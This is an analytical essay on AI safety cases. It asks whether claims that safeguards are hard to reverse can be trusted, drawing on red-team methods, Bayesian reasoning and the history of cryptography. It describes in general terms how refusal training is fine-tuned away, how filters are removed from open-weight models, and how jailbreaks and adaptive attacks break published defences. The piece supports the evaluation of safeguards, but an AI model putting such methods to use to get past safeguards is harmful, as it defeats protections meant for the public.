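# Should AI safety cases rest on the presumed difficulty of reversing safeguards?

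## What is a safety case, and what would it mean to reverse a safeguard?

A safety case is a structured argument for why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, together with the evidence behind it. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, rail, defence and healthcare took it up later. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply it to AI. Two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mention safety cases in their published safety policies.

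Some safety arguments for AI models hold only if nobody knows how to undo a safeguard with the resources an attacker could obtain. A safeguard is any measure that keeps the model from giving harmful help. Cryptographers have relied on similar claims for decades. No one has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are hard to break; people trust them because many able attackers have tried and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in a joint statement on weaknesses their researchers found in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, say that a system earns trust by surviving repeated attacks. Cryptographers also learned to write down their assumptions and prove what follows from them.

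### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: an objective the system has to meet, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that an aircraft propeller will stay in one piece after striking a bird of up to two kilograms at take-off speed. The evidence is records of tests in which engineers fired dead birds at a spinning propeller. The argument is that these records support the claim because the test birds were as heavy and as fast as the claim requires, and the production propellers match the ones tested. An assumption is something the manufacturer takes as given, such as that the aircraft will not fly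 from airfields with much heavier birds. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, geese fly in flocks, but the engineers fired one bird at a time. The manufacturer can run more tests to address this, narrow the claim, or acknowledge the defeater and leave it unresolved.

Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI safety case for resting its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object more broadly that AI developers tend to call a model safe to deploy because they looked for problems at the end and found none. An aircraft, by contrast, is fit to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with bird-strike tests as one step among many. This objection applies directly to safeguards, where the main evidence is often that a red team (people paid or invited to attack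 a safeguard before real attackers do) failed to defeat it.

An open defeater does not by itself make a safety case fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for an AI agent in a company. One defeater in its table is that long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The table leaves this defeater open, with a note that better evidence or arguments cannot resolve it. In general, though, an open defeater means that the developer needs more evidence or argument. Any claim that a safeguard is hard to undo always has the defeater that somebody may find an attack that takes fewer resources than the ones now known.

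### Lacking an ability and being kept from using it

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. It requires that the model be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To test this, a red team works out how someone might cause harm with the model and designs stand-in tasks that are at least as easy as causing that harm. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those tasks, training it further on a smaller set of data, and checks that it still fails them.

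Alternatively, the developer can concede that the model has the ability and argue that something blocks its use. Clymer and colleagues distinguish control arguments, in which measures around the model prevent harm, from trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could do harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends. In both cases the model still has the ability, and safety depends on the block continuing to work.

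The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which applies the inability argument to hacking. According to the template, the argument works for weak systems but becomes less convincing for stronger ones. As test scores approach the threshold for danger, it gets harder to be sure that the tests capture a system's real ability or that the threshold is in the right place. Developers of more capable models therefore also need arguments based on safeguards.

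The division is not sharp. Some safeguards are meant to make a model incapable of a task by keeping the relevant knowledge out of it or removing that knowledge later. If an attacker can put the knowledge back, then "the model cannot do this" really means "teaching the model to do this takes more effort than the attacker will make". The fine-tuning test that Clymer and colleagues prescribe is meant to detect this, but it covers only as much fine-tuning as the developer tries. Buhl and colleagues quantify that amount in an illustrative sketch, with a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for further training that uses on the order of a tenth of the original computing. Beyond that buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

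### Safeguards, and who can get at them

Five kinds of safeguard matter here. Refusal training uses examples and feedback to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but it does not remove the model's knowledge. Filters are separate programs that inspect the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or an ability from a finished model. In data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model against attacks on its parameters, often by simulating such attacks during training and adjusting the model until they have less effect.

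How much protection each of these safeguards gives depends on what the attacker can access. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn input text into output text. With a hosted model, the file stays on computers the developer controls, and users send in text and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and alter it.

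Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model without its filter, because the filter is a separate program. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call this trivial. The holder can also train the model further and change the effects of refusal training or unlearning, since those effects are stored in the weights. A user of a hosted model can do neither, because both the filter and the model run on someone else's machine.

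Users of a hosted model can still sometimes find a wording that gets a harmful answer past its safeguards. This is known as a jailbreak, and it works on open-weight models too. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers retrain a hosted model on their own data without seeing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have shown weaknesses through this route as well. The developer can at least inspect the data and refuse a customer, but reliably detecting disguised harmful data is still an open problem.

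Casper and colleagues conclude that, with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model, so a defender can at most hope to make the work onerous. If they are right, the claim that a safeguard "cannot be undone" is not literally true. The claim to examine is how hard the safeguard is to undo, and it must specify an attack budget, meaning the time, money, computing, data and skill that the attacker is assumed to have.

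### What counts as a reversal

Reversing a safeguard means restoring the harmful behaviour or ability it was meant to block, while keeping the model useful. The model's usefulness is part of the definition because heavy-handed retraining can wreck a model. For example, an attacker might retrain a model until it agrees to every chemistry request, but damage it so badly that it gets the chemistry wrong. A test that counts refusals would score this as a complete success for the attacker, but it is not a reversal because the model can't provide the help the attacker wanted.

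A test of a safeguard has to measure whether the model complies with the attacker's requests after the attack, and whether it can carry them out competently. If the model complies and has regained its dangerous skill, the safeguard should count as reversed, even if the model has lost unrelated skills such as writing sonnets. Some attacks will restore only part of the dangerous skill, so a safety case should specify in advance how much recovery is too much.

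Any method of defeating a safeguard counts as reversing it. An attacker may retrain the weights, remove a filter or find a jailbreak. They may also leave the model unchanged and supply the information it lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats because of data filtering, but could still answer questions on the subject when given a text containing the answer.

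Defining a reversal is easier than measuring how difficult it is. Different researchers count fine-tuning steps (single updates to the weights), the amount of text the attacker trains on, computing power or effort, and these measures do not convert neatly into one another. Casper and colleagues point out that running thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be more expensive, but they think it is unclear how much of a barrier that is.

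### Ciphers, hash functions and the word "broken"

Cryptographers have a common unit, the bit, for measuring how hard a cipher is to break. A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and in modern practice only the key has to be secret, while the method can be public. An attacker can always try every key in turn. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

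A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a fingerprint here, which people use to check that nobody has altered a file. Two different inputs with the same fingerprint form a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but a hash function is secure if nobody can find one. Among q inputs there are about q^2/2 pairs, and with an n-bit fingerprint each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^n. A match therefore becomes likely once q is around 2^(n/2), which is far smaller than the 2^n possible fingerprints. For SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs, this is about 2^128 evaluations.

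The security level expresses this work as a power of two. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an algorithm's *security strength* as N bits if breaking it requires 2^N operations. In practice, nobody knows how many operations breaking a cipher requires. The N that people quote is based on the best known attack, so it can fall suddenly when someone finds a better one.

The time needed for 2^64 operations differs enormously from the time needed for 2^128. A single processor doing a billion operations a second would need about 585 years for 2^64. The Bitcoin network, a worldwide collection of machines computing hash functions, better shows what a great deal of money can buy. It computed nearly 1.1 × 10^21 hashes a second in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). At that rate, 2^64 operations take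 about a sixtieth of a second, while 2^128 take nearly ten billion years. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson did the same calculation for 2^128 using the network's speed at the time and got 2^38 years, or about 275 billion. The network's growth since then has cut the time by a factor of nearly thirty, which is equivalent to removing only about five of the 128 bits. At this level, faster hardware alone is a slow threat, so the main concern is a cleverer method.

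Cryptographers are therefore strict about what counts as an attack. Aumasson defines an attack as any method that violates a security assumption of the algorithm, and only the number of operations matters, even if it is impractically large. The best known attack on the full version of AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key, takes about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128. It also needs 2^88 samples of encrypted text with their originals, and Aumasson estimates that it would take more resources than trying every key. The designers of another hash function, SHA-3, lengthened its scrambling process from 18 rounds to 24 after an attack that would take 2^1024 operations. For comparison, Aumasson (2025) notes in *6 years after too much crypto* that the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

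"Broken" has the same strict sense. Cryptographers use the word for an algorithm that is weaker than expected, whether or not anyone can get into a working system, as the security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). In December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged a rapid move to newer algorithms, and Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a widely used scheme, was broken. Aumasson would rather keep "broken" for attacks that someone could carry out now or soon, such as one of 2^80 operations, and call a cipher "wounded" when the best attack takes around 2^100. The strict usage has the advantage of identifying a failed prediction long before anyone gets hurt, but it only works if somebody made a numerical prediction.

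Should a safety case for an AI model rest on the claim that nobody knows how to reverse its safeguards within a realistic attack budget? How can the history of ciphers and hash functions, many of which looked just as safe before they were broken, help us decide which of these claims to believe?

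## What does "no known attack undoes this" claim, and what do failed attacks show?

A developer who says that no known attack undoes a safeguard is reporting on a search. Some people looked for an attack and did not find one cheap enough to matter. The safety case needs more than this: the people who attack the model after its release must not find one either. Written out, the argument goes roughly as follows:

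1. Without its safeguards, the model could help someone cause serious harm.
2. The testers had at least as much skill, time and money as the attackers the developer worries about.
3. The testers could not reverse the safeguards, or needed more effort than those attackers would make.
4. So those attackers will fail or give up.

A safety case can document that testers failed to undo a safeguard. It is harder to show that the testers were as capable as the attackers, and harder still to infer that everyone else would fail too. The testers may have failed because no attack works, or because they tried the wrong ones.

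### From red-team hours to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers. The model can give users real help in causing large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that it is incapable of doing so. The developer instead argues that its safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, measured for example in deaths per year or financial damage.

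The attacker in this case is a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer defends against novices with refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities.

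To test this, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps a novice would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get answers, using any wording and taking the requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The developer can then plot a curve for each red-teamer, relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

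The developer has to adjust these curves before using them. Banning red-teamers would waste their time and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. A red-teamer who finds a vulnerability could also get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next daily patch, whereas a novice working on a real project can use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore patches after 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Finally, it merges the curves and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. Because Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, they recommend red-teaming continuously instead of relying on one trend line between occasional tests.

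An "uplift model" then turns hours into risk. For any given situation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Experts estimate most of these quantities, with help from tests of what the model can do. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

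In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by costing the attacker time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time from the red team's trend. The novice has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make ten attempts a year and that anyone who gets 60 answers has a one in twenty chance of success. Without safeguards, getting 60 answers takes 30 days, and 40% of novices keep trying that long. That gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. Now suppose the red team finds that the safeguards add 90 days. Only 2% of novices keep trying for 120 days, so the rate falls to 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. The whole twentyfold reduction comes from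 the 90-day delay the red team found. If somebody then posts a universal jailbreak online (a method that works on practically any request), the delay shrinks to almost nothing and the rate returns to about one success every five years.

Clymer and colleagues plan for this. Their developer keeps red-teaming after release, lets the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice might, and commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning. They simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross T because novices need time to make progress, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and concede that the case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

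This safety case relies on how long the red team took to get through the safeguards, rather than on a failure to get through. The outline's claim that the evaluation is conservative depends on the red-teamers being more competent on average than novices, at least as well resourced, and well paid for success. When a red-teamer gets through in 90 days, the fastest way through takes *at most* 90 days. The safety case needs it to take *at least* about that long, and that lower bound comes from the assumption that the red team is better than the attackers, not from the red team's data.

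The assumption is plausible for a novice working alone, but less so when many people are trying, because a novice needs no skill if one expert publishes a method. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the safety case, AISI expects both new methods and more attackers after release. For many of the other claims in the outline, the only evidence is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and describe its assumptions as ones "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative".

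### Testing a model that anyone can retrain

Bans, patches and the one-month response all require the developer to keep control of the model. OpenAI gave up that control over gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, when it released them in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues attacked the larger model themselves and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

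Further training reversed the refusal training, cutting the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while leaving its general abilities intact. OpenAI released the model anyway because its safety case depended on how dangerous the model could become without refusals, rather than on the refusals themselves. To assess that danger, the researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

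On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. Extra training in hacking made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network break-ins without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training technology had not brought the model to the High level.

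Here "we tried and failed" means that OpenAI tried and failed to make the model dangerous. This is an inability argument supported by a fine-tuning test, like the one that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues prescribed in 2024. Its great strength is that few attackers could match OpenAI's staff and training software. However, Wallace and colleagues say that a stronger attack might have made the model more dangerous, because their training data were small and had gaps, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also think that more training on the kind of material OpenAI had filtered out might have added dangerous knowledge. The result covers only the attacks they ran, and a determined attacker could try others.

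OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One that METR considered urgent was to give clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know that the model stayed below the thresholds but not what they are, so they cannot work out the equivalent of what cryptographers call the security margin, the distance between what the best known attack achieves and a full break. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that heavily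 retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

### Stress tests and the European rules

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that a developer write down why its safeguards are sufficient, identify the assumptions on which that argument depends, and have a red team attack those assumptions. The team may be internal or external. It may have full knowledge of the safeguards, or attack a version with loosened thresholds that is easier to defeat. Cryptographers similarly attack a cipher with some of its rounds removed to get an idea of the full cipher's safety margin.

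For a model with dangerous abilities, the results go into what Google DeepMind calls a "red teamed" safety case. Its premise is again a measure of effort, namely how hard red-teamers found it to reach the dangerous ability. The company acknowledges that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues attempt to supply that link with their uplift model, but its parameters are uncertain, so the link still takes a lot of guesswork.

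In Europe, a developer's claim also has to satisfy a regulator. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters say they assumed that the relevant obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking, though the Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". They must also take into account how they release the model.

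For a European safety report, testing methods have to match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the developer has shown the model to be as safe as an existing one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The developer then reports why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. In such a report, "we tried and failed" therefore means that the safeguards withstood testers comparable to the expected attackers.

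The Code of Practice also requires developers to set a safety margin and, in doing so, to consider possible errors in their assessments, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". So when a developer reports that its testers failed to undo a safeguard, it should also consider how often such reports have turned out to be wrong.

### How far a failed attack should shift the odds

Here, a safeguard is breakable if an attack that can be found with today's methods would reverse it within the stated budget. For a graded claim like that of Clymer and colleagues, it is breakable if an attack would take much less effort than claimed. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of being breakable before any testing, and a red team has a 60% chance of finding a break if one exists. If the team fails, how likely should a developer think it is that the safeguard is breakable?

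The team can fail in two ways. Either the safeguard is breakable and the team misses the break, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or the safeguard is unbreakable, which has probability 0.5. The total probability of failure is therefore 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the failed attack lowers the chance that the safeguard is breakable from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

More teams help if they are independent. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that a break exists by 0.4, the chance of missing a break that exists. Three failures multiply the odds by 0.4^3 = 0.064, which lowers a 50% probability to about 6%. Teams are independent here if one team missing an existing break doesn't make the next team more likely to miss it. Teams that trained together, use the same software and start from the same list of published jailbreaks tend to miss the same things. If they share exactly the same blind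 spot, the second and third failures add no evidence and the probability stays at 29%.

| Chance of being breakable before testing | After one failure | After three independent failures | After three failures with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 6% | 29% |
| 90% | 78% | 37% | 78% |

Real teams probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an existing break is of a kind no team would think to look for, and that each team independently misses a quarter of the rest. A single team still misses 40% of breaks, as before. But after three teams fail, there is still about an 18% chance that the safeguard is breakable, and further failures can't bring it below about 17%. Hiring a fourth team with the same habits would be a waste of money, and the developer would do better to look for people who work differently.

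The starting probability matters just as much. If the safeguard had a 90% chance of being breakable before testing, three independent failed attacks lower that to about 37%, and getting below 5% would take six. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore reason correctly from the same red-team report and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

In all of these figures, "breakable" covers only attacks that someone could find with present methods, because those are the only attacks a test can miss. Suppose that three independent failures have left a 6% chance of a break, and that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody invents a new method that works within the budget. After three years, the chance that a workable attack exists is 1 − 0.94 × 0.9^3, or about 31%, and most of that comes from methods the testers did not have. This is a particular problem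 for open-weight models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the methods of 2025, but anyone who keeps a copy can try the methods of 2030 on it.

### Where the starting probability should come from

A developer could simply choose the 50%. It would be better to look at what happened to earlier defences that their designers had tested and found sound.

The longest record comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and defeated six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 more and defeated all of them, even though the designers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, which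 are attacks tailored to the specific defence.

The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the attack success rate was 96%, compared with a reported 2%. Even the most resistant of the filters they tried let 71% of attacks through.

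Across the three surveys, attacks wholly or substantially broke 31 of 34 defences and partly broke one more. That 91% is not a failure rate for safeguards in general, because the researchers chose which defences to examine rather than sampling at random. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers, so the record partly reflects what one unusually skilled group can do. Most of the defences were also research prototypes that the attackers faced one at a time, whereas a company can stack several and ban people who keep probing. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked. They did not measure the resources needed to break it, so their results do not refute a claim that breaking a safeguard would take more than a particular budget.

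The commercial record is more mixed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. It also reports a recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Companies with large safety teams evidently still release breakable safeguards, although results differ considerably between models.

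A starting probability near 90% seems more defensible than 50% for a new defence that only its own designers have tested. A developer who wants to start lower should have to explain how its safeguard differs from the 34.

The surveys are also evidence about the other number in the calculation, the chance that a test finds a break if one exists. Nasr and colleagues compared several kinds of tests on a subset of their cases. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded in none of these cases, an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded in 69%, and the more than 500 participants in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

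If we treat these percentages as rough detection rates, the fixed set was worthless as evidence. A test that never finds a break will fail whether or not one exists, so if the probability of a break starts at 90%, the test's failure leaves it at 90%. A failure by the automated search would have lowered it to about 74%. Many of the near-zero figures that designers published came from fixed sets of this kind and gave them little reason for reassurance. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of a defence can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

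### Which security claims can turn out to be wrong

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system with no known weakness may be secure, or it may have a weakness that nobody has found yet.

Herley argues that this counts more against people who warn that a safeguard will fail than against people who claim that it works. One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep attackers out. But nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure, in the sense that somebody will eventually break it, unless the claim includes a deadline. Herley says that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. No number of such years could disprove the warning that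 someone will eventually guess it.

A developer who claims that no novice with less than $30,000 can get past its safeguards could be proved wrong. A critic who says "all safeguards fall in the end" may well be right, but nothing could show otherwise. Casper and colleagues' conclusion that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model has the same problem to a lesser degree, because whenever an attempt fails one can reply that the fine-tuning was not enough. Herley makes this complaint about the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which can be made to fit any outcome. Developers can be just as evasive when they say "our safeguards are highly robust", which is hard to refute because it does not specify which attack would count against it.

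Herley applies the same test to the assumptions behind a security argument. A successful attack will expose a developer's mistaken assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will expose a mistaken assumption that they can, so the unnecessary precaution stays in place indefinitely. Clymer and colleagues face this problem when they suggest making every uncertain estimate conservative. This makes the safety case harder to refute by attack, but if novices are much less capable than the developer assumes, no experience will reveal it. Clymer and colleagues themselves worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

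A refutable claim does not help much if the refutation stays secret. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for a drained bank account. But a criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and nobody monitors what happens to an open-weight model on a private machine. A year without reported attacks after release is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Companies can try to get attacks reported, as Anthropic does by inviting security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. However, the company notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so even a reported attack does not necessarily settle whether the safety case has failed.

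*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more constructive view of the same asymmetry. Following the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, it argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, with each new claim taking account of how the last one was broken. Ciphers have been tested this way in public for decades, while most AI safeguards have been tested for a few months, often in private.

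Failed attacks are still informative, and Herley's asymmetry doesn't make all unbroken safeguards equally doubtful. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Both could still be jailbroken, but that much extra effort will put off many attackers. AISI could only have measured the difference by seriously trying to break the models.

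The Bayesian calculation also supports this if the testers are good enough. Suppose the probability that a break exists starts at 90%. If three independent teams each have a 90% chance of finding an existing break and all fail, that probability falls below 1%. If each team has only a 60% chance, it falls to 37%. To get near a 90% detection rate, testers need plenty of time and money, full knowledge of the safeguard, freedom to adapt their methods to it, and no stake in the release. A developer can measure the rate by giving the same teams safeguards with known flaws and counting how many they find.

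## What did cryptography gain from stated assumptions and reductions?

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers judged their schemes much as AI developers now judge safeguards, by seeing whether other people could break them. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, recalls that confidence in a scheme came only from smart people failing to find an attack.

Adi Shamir, Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman designed a way to play poker over the telephone, using encrypted numbers as cards. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) describes attacking the scheme after noticing that encrypting a number did not change whether it was a square in the scheme's arithmetic. A dealer could use this to control who got the aces. Rivest sent a fix that stopped the dealer from cheating, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's hand, which is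 enough to win in the long run. Nobody had defined what the scheme was supposed to hide, so it was hard to tell whether a fix was complete.

Cryptographers found a way out of this cycle. They define what counts as breaking a scheme, name a problem they assume is hard, and give a proof, called a reduction, that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve that problem.

### The one-time pad, which needs no hardness assumption

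One kind of encryption is secure however much computing power the attacker has. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a paper from 1949, gives an example with two possible messages, "yes" and "no". The sender and receiver toss a coin beforehand to choose one of two keys:

| Message | Sent under key A | Sent under key B |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an eavesdropper knows this table and already thinks that "yes" is 90% likely. She intercepts a 0. Either the message was "yes" under key A, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or it was "no" under key B, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance of "yes" is therefore 0.45/0.5, or 90%, the same as before. Shannon calls this perfect secrecy. The one-time pad extends the method to longer messages by having the sender and receiver toss a new coin for every bit. It is secure only if the key is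 random, secret and never reused. If the sender used the same coin toss for two answers, the eavesdropper would learn whether the answers were the same.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. For any intercepted text, every possible message must produce that text under some key, or the eavesdropper could rule that message out. But one key cannot turn two messages into the same text, because then the receiver could not tell which one the sender meant. So there must be a different key for each message. To send a gigabyte of data this way, people must first deliver a gigabyte of key by a safe route. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are few possible messages.

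With a shorter key, an attacker with unlimited time can succeed by trying every key, so security depends on how much work breaking the cipher takes. The number of keys is a poor guide to that work. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, and a machine testing a million a second would need trillions of years to try them all. But a codebreaker can cut the possibilities to about 2 × 10^14 by counting how often each letter occurs in a 200-letter message, and further clues of this kind soon narrow them to the right key.

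Shannon warned that it was not enough for a cipher to resist the standard methods of attack, because many ciphers had resisted every known method and then been broken by a new one. He suggested that a designer could try to describe attacks in terms general enough to cover any method, or could construct the cipher so that breaking it required solving some problem "known to be laborious". The second suggestion is the idea behind a reduction. Shannon had no such theorem for a practical cipher, and he had not defined what "breaking" would mean against an attacker with limited time.

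### Security as a game

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) supplied that definition. Earlier designers had aimed to stop attackers from recovering a message, but an attacker may learn a lot without recovering all of it. They compare this limited protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief, because close friends will still recognise the person and strangers can still see their height and hair colour.

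In their 1984 journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) express security in terms that amount to a game. The attacker chooses two messages, m0 and m1, and receives an encryption of one of them. The attacker then answers 0 or 1 to guess which it was. The attacker's advantage is

Adv = | Pr[answer is 1, given an encryption of m1] − Pr[answer is 1, given an encryption of m0] |

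Suppose an attacker answers "1" in 60% of games when the message is m1 and in 45% when it is m0. The difference, 0.15, is the attacker's advantage. An attacker who ignores the encrypted text has an advantage of 0, and one who always answers correctly has an advantage of 1. Rogaway gives 0.9 as an example of a large advantage and 2^-40, about one in a trillion, as a small one.

Against the one-time pad, every attacker has an advantage of exactly 0. No scheme with keys shorter than its messages can match this. If the key has 128 bits and each message has 1,000 bits, an attacker with unlimited time can try all 2^128 keys and see which of the two messages could have produced the encrypted text. The definition therefore has to limit the attacker's work. A scheme is secure if no attacker within the limit has more than a negligible advantage.

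Goldwasser and Micali proved that if attackers cannot win this game, seeing a message's encryption does not help them efficiently work out anything about the message. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy, restricted to attackers with limited computing power.

The definition rules out any public-key scheme in which the same message always produces the same encrypted text. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only its owner can decrypt. So an attacker can encrypt m0 and m1 and see which result matches the encrypted text they were given. That gives an advantage of 1, even if recovering an unknown message is hard. Public-key encryption therefore has to include randomness, so that a message has many possible encryptions.

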